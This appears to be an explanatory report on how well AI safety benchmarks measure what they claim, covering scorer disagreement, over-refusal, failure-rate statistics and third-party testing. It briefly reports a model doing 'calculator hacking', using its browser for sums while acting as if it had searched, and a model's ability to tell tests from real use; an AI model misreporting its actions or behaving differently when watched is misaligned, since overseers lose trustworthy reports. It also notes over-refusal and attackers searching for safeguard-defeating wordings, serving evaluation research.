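Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, those for the same capability tended to rank models similarly. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same safety concept was 0.29 lower. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe text, correlations were often close to zero or negative, so a model that ranked high on one bias benchmark could easily rank low on another.

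Desai and colleagues note that the benchmarks may still be well made, since a concept such as bias may have several aspects. A test of stereotypes in stories and a test of loan decisions could both be sound. But neither would then measure bias as a whole, and a developer that reports only one leaves the other kind of bias untested.

Even when benchmarks for the same capability correlate strongly, they may not measure that capability specifically. Leaving summarisation aside, benchmarks for different capabilities correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same one, so a reasoning benchmark may measure much the same thing as a knowledge benchmark.

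Refusal benchmarks partly measure what they are named after. A refusal benchmark checks whether a model declines harmful requests, and an over-refusal benchmark checks whether it wrongly declines harmless ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Higher scores mean better behaviour on both, and the correlation between them averaged −0.42. Designers of over-refusal benchmarks expected this, because a model that declines almost everything will do well on the first kind and badly on the second. The result held for older and newer models and when the judge was changed. A general tendency to refuse could explain part of the pattern, but the correlation is far enough from −1 for each score to add information. If a developer publishes only the refusal score, readers can't see how often the model wrongly declines harmless requests.

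### The influence of format

Scores on two benchmarks can also correlate because the benchmarks share a format. Desai and colleagues distinguished three formats: multiple-choice questions, free text that must match a set answer, and free text that a language model judges. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted the correlation of each pair from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The weight on format was 0.275 and on concept 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with and without a language-model judge, the weight on format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

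The comparison is less decisive than it appears from these figures, because the benchmarks in this group that test the same concept mostly also share a format. Every benchmark with a language-model judge tests refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks use such a judge. The exception is a multiple-choice test, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, but it is only one case.

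The bias benchmarks give stronger evidence, since several of them report separate scores for gender and race. If gender bias is a distinct trait, two benchmarks' gender scores should correlate more strongly than one benchmark's gender and race scores. This is the third requirement of the multitrait-multimethod test, and the bias benchmarks fail it by a wide margin. Desai and colleagues found that scores from the same benchmark for different groups correlated more strongly than scores from different benchmarks for the same group, by an average of 0.72.

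When the researchers split the models by release date at October 2024, the main results appeared in both groups, so weak or outdated models do not explain them. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models, at 0.38 compared with 0.21 among the older ones.

### A bias benchmark that follows reasoning

BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. One question asks who is strong after stating only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Other BBQ questions include the information needed to answer them.

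Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score had a higher average correlation, ignoring sign, with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This was a low threshold to exceed, because the bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another. Earlier results from Ren and colleagues suggest a plausible mechanism. Scores on the questions with full information correlated with general ability at 0.77, while scores on the ambiguous ones correlated at −0.37. An accuracy score that averages the two kinds mixes reading comprehension with whatever the ambiguous questions measure.

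BBQ includes the fully informed questions for comparison with the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results on the fully informed questions as a safety metric. Developers still rely on BBQ. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. It was one of two that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6.

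Another fairness benchmark, part of the DecodingTrust collection, has a different flaw. A model must use details such as age, education, race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and it gets a worse score if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may show larger gaps and so score worse. Scores on the benchmark were more strongly correlated with scores on knowledge tests than with scores on bias tests, and models that did better on the knowledge tests tended to do worse on the benchmark.

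### Who decides what is unsafe

These comparisons treat each benchmark as a whole. To find which part causes the disagreement, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) split five benchmarks into their prompts and their scorers, then applied every scorer to every set of prompts, making 25 combinations. All five benchmarks draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of large AI companies, so they appear to share a definition of harm. The study tested 13 open models, including three altered to stop them refusing and six that developers had trained further, some for finance or medicine.

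Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked that answer. Any difference between scorers on the same set of prompts must therefore come from the scoring. The table shows the results for one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer taken from | Judge | What counts as unsafe | Share of answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Giving some kind of answer | 97% |
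| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | Answering specifically and convincingly | About 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Raising an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Scoring 4 or 5 out of 5 for breaking the policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Containing specific harmful details | About 12% |

The top figure comes from a small, old judge that marks almost any answer as unsafe, so including it exaggerates how much judges ordinarily differ. Without it, the share of answers marked unsafe still varies almost fourfold, from 12% to 45%. Much of that variation comes from reasonable differences in how "unsafe" is defined. An assessor worried about practical help for criminals might want the JailbreakBench rule, and a company worried about its reputation might prefer HarmEval's. But if both publish the result as "the unsafe response rate", readers can't tell that the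 two figures measure different things.

Across all the combinations, changing the scorer affected a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. The pattern appeared in 8 of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. They cannot say which part of a scorer matters most, because they always changed the judge, its instructions, the scale and the cut-off together.

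The prompts also matter, partly because they affect how easy the answers are to score. Scorers disagreed most about answers to prompts from HarmEval, which selected them with a filter for toxic language. They disagreed least about answers to prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, which chose requests that a model could answer specifically. A rude question may get a vague answer that is hard to classify, whereas a request for specific instructions usually gets either the instructions or a refusal.

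This hardly changes which models rank as safest or least safe, but it can move models in the middle a long way. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination that the researchers ranked, and two of the models altered to stop refusing stayed among the four least safe. (The researchers left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of the rankings because it barely distinguished the models.) In the middle, a model trained further for finance moved across nine of the thirteen places, and Meditron3, a medical model, moved across six. Vendors often sell models adapted to a particular field, so a hospital choosing between two such models could get a different winner by changing the scorer.

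### Ten kinds of harm

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also applied the third requirement of the multitrait-multimethod test to ten categories of harm. For each category, they compared its average correlation across different benchmarks to its average correlation with other categories within the same benchmark.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
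| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The first four categories pass. But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval around a single correlation of 0.8 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Averaging over pairs of benchmarks narrows the interval somewhat, though every pair uses the same 13 models. The first seven categories are therefore close to tied, and the results don't justify treating economic harm as validated and malware as refuted. The evidence against the last three categories is much stronger, because the benchmarks clearly rank models differently on them.

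Scorers disagree partly because some answers are borderline. A model asked how someone could use a data breach to obtain private information may explain the general mechanism without giving steps. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only answers with usable detail. Scorers also disagree about answers that decline a request about race or politics and then discuss the subject anyway. They disagree less about fraud, because they can usually tell whether the model wrote a requested fake invoice.

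The choice of models limits these results. All 13 are open, and the four standard ones have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Stronger models might give fewer borderline answers because they refuse more consistently, or more because they write more nuanced partial refusals. Small size probably does not explain the disagreement between benchmarks, though, since Desai and colleagues found weak agreement between benchmarks in a pool that included much larger models and closed ones. Nobody has yet repeated the swap of prompts and scorers on the leading models.

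### Is refusal one thing?

Even a single benchmark can combine several traits. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted by Stanford University, averages results from five datasets. Four of them concern a model's tendency to decline dangerous or forbidden requests, which Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) call harmful refusal in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. On three of those four, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average.

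A benchmark is saturated when it no longer distinguishes between the models being tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. A high score on a saturated benchmark may be accurate, but it gives a buyer no reason to prefer one leading model to another.

The fourth dataset, HarmBench, still had an average pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 models on 398 of its items. Of these items, 199 were direct harmful requests, 99 placed a harmful request in a longer scenario and 100 asked for copyrighted text.

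They used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In a common version, the probability that a model passes an item is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *θ* is how strongly the model tends to refuse, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates models with a stronger tendency to refuse from those with a weaker one. If refusing harmful requests is a single trait, one value of *θ* per model should predict its results well. If it is several traits, each model needs several values of *θ*.

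Stewart and colleagues fitted the equations to four-fifths of the results and used them to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when an equation gives a higher probability to the actual result. The best single-trait version, which also allowed for a minimum chance of passing each item, had a log-loss of 0.322. A version with a separate trait for each of the three types of item had a log-loss of 0.258. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the actual result therefore rose from about 72% to 77%. The three-trait version predicted better in all five random splits of the data.

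A model's tendency to pass tests with direct requests correlated at 0.79 with its tendency to pass tests with requests in longer scenarios, but at only 0.45 with its tendency to pass copyright items. The researchers' explanation is that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, and much less on whether it recognises a harmful request. When they removed the copyright items, using two traits instead of one still improved predictions, but it lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raised the typical probability assigned to the actual result by about one percentage point. For many purposes, a single score may therefore be enough to cover refusing direct requests and refusing the same kinds of request in longer scenarios.

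Including copyright items in the overall score can mislead a buyer. Suppose model A passes 90% of the other 298 items and 40% of the copyright items, while model B passes 75% and 85%. Both score just over 77% overall, but model B lets through two and a half times as many dangerous requests.

Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that had the same estimated tendency to refuse. If the score measures one trait, the developer should not affect these models' results on any item. The developer made a difference on 13 of the 398 items when a single score covered them all, but on only one when each type of item had its own score. Averaging different types of items may have produced most of those differences, but the researchers warn that separate scores can also hide real differences between developers. The comparison included only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

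The analysis is also limited by its reliance on HELM's scoring, in which two language models judge each answer. It counts an item as passed only if both give full marks. HarmBench's own scorer might well produce a different pattern, given how much the choice of scorer mattered in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's tests.

### What a score can be cited for

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to show how a claim can be limited to what the evidence supports. They judge it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems. The evidence is less clear for its creators' description of it as a probe of "informal reasoning", because the problems also require reading and arithmetic. Leaked questions have probably raised scores over time too.

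Claims based on safety scores should also be limited to what the benchmark tested. No benchmark supports the claim that "the model is 95% safe". A developer could properly write that version 3 declined 190 of HarmBench's 199 direct harmful requests, provided it names the judges and the pass mark. Khan and Hadfield-Menell would have the developer publish the judge's version, settings and instructions, the scale, the cut-off, and the evidence that the judge is accurate on current models. Another assessor could then repeat the test or change one part of it.

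Benchmark scores can also support a comparison between models tested under identical conditions, as long as the scores differ by more than chance would produce. The comparison is stronger if it holds with a second scorer and a second set of prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell advise using at least two benchmarks for illegal activity, malware and financial advice. A developer that claims an advantage on privacy, hate or political campaigning should name the benchmark and give its definition, since another benchmark may well reverse the ranking.

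Developers can use a fixed benchmark to detect changes between versions of their own model. If the refusal score falls from 95% to 80% with the same prompts and scorer, something has changed and they should investigate, even if nobody agrees on the ideal definition of harm. A rise is harder to interpret. The model may also be refusing more harmless requests, so developers should report the over-refusal score too. A developer that credits the rise to safety research should also show that it is larger than greater general ability would produce. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting each benchmark's correlation with capability for this reason.

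One failed item can refute a sweeping claim. If a person reads a model's answer and confirms that it gives working instructions for a fraud, the developer can no longer say that the model never gives such instructions.

The hospital choosing a discharge-summary assistant can therefore use a BBQ score to judge how the underlying model answers short questions about social groups. To find out whether the assistant leaves more out of the summaries of patients who need an interpreter, the hospital has to compare those summaries with other patients'.

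## How much testing does a safety claim need?

Suppose a vendor claims that its hospital chatbot gives dangerous answers to fewer than one in 1,000 patient questions. A testing firm asks the chatbot 1,000 such questions and finds no dangerous answers. This is only limited support for the claim, because a chatbot that answered three in 1,000 questions dangerously would still pass the same test about one time in twenty.

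### The rule of three

Let *p* be the true failure rate, the chance that a randomly chosen question gets a dangerous answer. The chance that *n* independent questions all get safe answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, so they set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

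If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests cannot establish that. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces bounds of this kind to work from 1934 and 1983.

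A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the test has to be longer.

| Claimed failure rate | Tests required if none fails | Tests required if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The hospital's vendor could run 3,000 tests. Testing would have been harder for Pieces Technologies, which advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000. If that rate was per summary, proving it directly would take 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination. At ten minutes per summary, a doctor would need about 28 years of full-time work to check them all.

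Large tests take less work when a program can check the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates failure rates on school mathematics problems with an evaluation size of one million. On one type of problem, the open model gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061%. A test of 1,000 questions would probably have given both models a perfect or nearly perfect score.

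### When the rule does not apply

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that the questions resemble real use. Test sets often include many versions of the same question, so the tests are not independent. For example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of wording with 7,725 prompts, which a model produced by rewriting 309 harmful requests 25 times each.

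Suppose a firm used a set like that and found no failures. If the prompts were independent, the bound would be 3/7,725, or 0.04%. If all 25 versions of a request always got the same result, the firm would in effect have only 309 tests and a bound of about 1%. For cases in between, survey statisticians divide the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions and *ρ* is the correlation between results for versions of the same request. With a *ρ* of 0.5, the 7,725 prompts count as about 590 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.5%.

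Different wordings of the same question are worth testing. Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes less than once in a million attempts. For the most effective of 25 rewrites of that question, they estimated a 19% chance of a harmful answer.

A model's answers to the same prompt also vary. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

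Errors by the scorer could explain part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. The judge must have done better than that on Olmo's answers, but a scorer has to be very accurate when failures are rare. Scorers can also miss failures. If a scorer catches only half of them, 1,000 tests with no flagged failures support an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%.

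The second assumption fails when the test leaves out part of real use. Suppose 5% of patients write to the chatbot in Polish, but the firm tests it only in English. The chatbot could fail every Polish question without affecting the result, so the bound on the overall failure rate is above 5%, however many English questions it answers safely.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. This shows that the model can tell them apart when asked, but not that it behaves differently when tested.

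Selective reporting can make a clean result worthless. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all 100 questions in a test, so a vendor who keeps drawing new sets of 100 will typically get a clean result within two or three attempts. The buyer therefore needs to know about every run. If the vendor has used the failed questions to correct the chatbot, the next test should also use new questions.

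Deliberate attackers break both assumptions, so the rule of three puts no limit on the harm from their attacks. They search for prompts that cause failures and share the ones they find, so thousands of later attempts may be copies of a single success. Suppose one wording in 100,000 defeats a chatbot's safeguards. A test of 10,000 random wordings will miss the weakness about 90% of the time. An attacker whose software tries 300,000 wordings has a 95% chance of finding it and can then reuse it.

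### Driverless cars

Counting works better for driverless cars, because crashes leave records and cars measure their own mileage. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

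It can take much longer to show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the equivalent distance is 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

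Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to its own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 0.67 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023.

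Waymo's 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million only by coincidence. RAND's figure is the distance that cars must cover without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than people's. Waymo's result compares injury crashes, which are hundreds of times more common than deaths. Its mileage is more than enough for that comparison, because detecting a difference of 82% takes much less driving than detecting one of 20%. At the national human rate, the same distance would produce only about three deaths, and Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths. It does report a combined category of crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, which were 95% less frequent, at about 3 instead of 58.

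This is a first-party assessment, because Waymo analysed its own cars, but outsiders can check much of it. American rules require operators to report crashes, and Waymo publishes its mileage, the list of crashes it counted and its methods, some of them in peer-reviewed journals. The human crash rate comes from police records for the same counties. Waymo left out freeways, gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raised the rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that last adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

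Outside researchers have also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, describes its separate analysis of about 50 million driverless miles in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers also had crash reports for other companies, including Cruise and Zoox, but could not calculate their crash rates because only Waymo's mileage was available.

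### Why chatbots are harder to count

Waymo's comparison needs a count of harms, a measure of exposure and a human baseline. The hospital may have none of these for its chatbot. If a patient follows bad advice and falls ill, there is no police report, as there often is after a car crash, and the illness may look like a complication of surgery. The patient may also go to another hospital without mentioning the chatbot.

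The vendor can count conversations, but outsiders usually can't. The number of questions about symptoms and medicines may be a better measure of exposure than the number of conversations, because someone who asks about visiting hours runs almost no risk. The baseline is also unclear, because without the chatbot patients might have phoned a nurse, searched the web, asked a relative or done nothing, and nobody records how often those alternatives lead to harm.

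The hospital's other product, the assistant that drafts discharge summaries, is easier to assess. The hospital knows how many summaries the assistant produces, and reviewers can compare them with summaries that doctors write, as reviewers did in Groningen. Reviewers still have to find the errors and do further work to learn whether an error harmed anyone.

### From benchmark scores to real use

Most benchmarks do not try to connect their scores to harm in real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) cover only known risks, for example by using a fixed list of attacks. Another 33 are designed to find new forms of an expected problem, and only two are designed to find problems nobody has foreseen.

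Risk depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, but 79% of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed use a pass rate as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. Yu and colleagues added benchmarks until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, rather than sampling at random, and they say readers should treat the counts as trends.

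The review also proposes a way to bring a benchmark score closer to real use. It multiplies the failure rate for each kind of request by how often people make such requests:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Yu and colleagues applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024. They took the refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the shares from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

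| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

I recalculated the last column using the refusal rates in the paper's appendix, which fit the formula. The paper's main table swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content, along with the results, so two of its rows do not fit. With the swapped rates, the formula would give 153 for violence and 901 for sexual content, so the ranking would be the same.

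The model's failure rate was about nine times as high on sexual content as on self-harm, but the expected number of failures is about a thousand times as high because people ask for sexual content much more often. A developer could use such figures to decide which failures to work on first, as long as it also considers severity, because one answer that encourages a suicidal person may matter more than a thousand explicit stories.

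The formula also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, but real requests may be more or less direct than those prompts. WildChat's users may not be typical either. Yu and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration of how much prevalence matters.

They also tried to include severity, using copyright claims against a medium-sized chatbot service. They multiplied a 0.6% failure rate under attack by a 1% share of attacks among requests, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, 3.65 million requests a year and typical damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year. The inputs are very rough. For instance, the 1% covers attacks of every kind, because no reliable figure exists for attacks aimed at copyrighted text. With damages of $2.9 million, near the top of the range in past cases, the result would be about $1.3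 million a year.

Two systems with the same failure rate can also do very different amounts of total harm. In a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave responses rated below "good" in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. They estimated the potential harm from OpenAI's model at about 14 times that from Anthropic's, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The rate per response is the useful figure for a parent choosing between the two, but a health ministry would also care about the total.

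### Forecasting rare failures

Weighting by prevalence doesn't help if a test is too small to show any failures. Researchers have tried to get more information from small tests by estimating how close each prompt came to causing a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the most dangerous prompts in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger deployment. For each prompt, they estimated the probability *p* that the model would produce the unwanted output. They converted *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to predict record floods, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended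 it. A test of 1,000 prompts shows roughly what score one prompt in 1,000 will exceed, and the extended line predicts the score that one in 100,000 will exceed.

Forecasts about misuse that used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72% and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further out. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

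The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. The test and deployment prompts came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less work than judging whole answers but may miss other ways of giving the same help. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts, but they have not tested it at that scale.

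Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make failures more common and then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the altered model's. For example, an answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as one-thousandth of a failure. If 100 of 500 answers are harmful and each has that weight, the estimated failure rate is 0.1/500, or 1 in 5,000.

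The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an outsider cannot use it on a closed model without the developer's help. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request. That many answers cannot confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000, such as their estimate of 5 in a trillion.

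Newer methods estimate the rates of still rarer failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the changes safety training made to a model to find a way to make its failures more frequent, then extrapolate back to the original rate. On versions of one small open model, Qwen3-8B, they estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled runs, plus a scan that needed little compute and no labels. Direct testing could take hundreds of thousands of runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) looks at probabilities as low as one in a billion and warns that some estimates come out too high, which could lead a developer to work on the wrong problem.

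OpenAI has compared forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with its behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. They scored the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used the rate of each kind as a forecast. After the model's release, they applied the same scorers to its real conversations.

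Across three releases, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five. That is impressive, but rates often change little from one model to the next, and for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did at least as well on average. The simulation was more useful for larger changes. It did better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

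The researchers' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for information, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one, which better engineering might reduce.

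More realistic simulation would not solve the sample size problem. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

Only developers have recent conversations from their own users. To see what an outsider could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 public WildChat conversations for each model. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts correctly picked which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not test whether public data would work as well for AI agents, which can make hundreds of calls to other software in a single task.

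## How do testing firms assess an AI application, and who checks the firms?

Organisations that use AI applications, called deployers, can hire specialist firms to test the applications. The contracts are usually private, but Singapore has published an unusual amount about how such firms work. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began pairing deployers with testing firms through the Global AI Assurance Pilot. By May the pilot had matched 17 deployers with 16 firms, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Nine of the applications were in full use, seven in limited use and one still in testing.

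The firms tested whole applications. One of them, Resaro, found in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that this matters because the same model could pass or fail hallucination tests depending on how the application structured its prompts and what subject it dealt with.

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total seems to include the pilot's 17 applications, since the newest group had 13.

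### Agreeing on the risks

The deployer begins an engagement by deciding which risks matter most. Some deployers in the pilot started from a long list of known AI risks and rated each one. Others, including Changi Airport, started from what could go wrong for their own users. The AI Verify Foundation considers the first approach more reassuring where regulation is a concern, and the second faster but harder to justify later.

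Inaccuracy was the most common concern, for 15 of the 17 applications. Harmful content and breaches of rules specific to the use came next, with nine applications each. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending local religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. A benchmark written elsewhere might well miss these.

Deployers know their own business, so it makes sense for them to set the priorities. But a deployer could leave out a risk that might embarrass it, and the pilot's short timetable meant that firms tested only some of the risks deployers named. A buyer reading a test report should therefore ask which risks the firm did not test.

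The firm and the deployer then choose a measure for each risk. These are some of the pilot's choices:

| Application | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for screening job candidates | Unfair bias | Selection rates compared by sex, race and both together |
| Drafting of emails to a bank's wealthy clients | Inconsistent drafts | Similarity between drafts written from the same inputs |
| Airport chatbot | Needless refusals | Share of refused requests that it should have answered |
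| Anti-money-laundering assistant | Inaccuracy | Whether amounts, dates and names are present and correct |
| Public health chatbot | Unsafe content | Points for how well it blocks requests outside its policy |

Even standard measures can have unclear definitions. Many testing tools score "faithfulness", which may mean either that the source supports everything in the answer or that the source contradicts nothing in it. If a discharge summary states that a patient slept well and the records don't mention sleep, the summary fails under the first definition but passes under the second.

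### Building the test cases

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Ready-made benchmarks helped with general risks such as toxic language, but no public benchmark contains the right answers to questions about a company's internal documents. In the AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), the testing firm AIDX similarly concludes from its work on the public health chatbot that fixed or universal test sets are inadequate for applications whose behaviour depends on context.

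Some firms used past records, which experts first had to label with the correct answers. Others made up new cases. Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document that a road safety chatbot draws on. Guardrails AI worked with Changi Airport to invent typical users, then generated many questions those users might ask. Resaro altered 100 ordinary queries, for example by deleting values or inserting errors, to test how the anti-money-laundering assistant handled flawed input.

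Each method can miss questions that real users ask. Questions written from a document will mostly be ones the document can answer, but users also ask about things it leaves out. Past records contain questions from before the application existed, and people may ask a chatbot different ones.

Most firms used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. If an application passes all 300 test cases, the rule of three supports at best a claim that it fails fewer than one time in 100. A hospital would want a far lower rate of dangerous advice.

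Testers can also get this arithmetic wrong. In a guest article in the pilot report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 prompts would give 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%.

### Choosing who marks the answers

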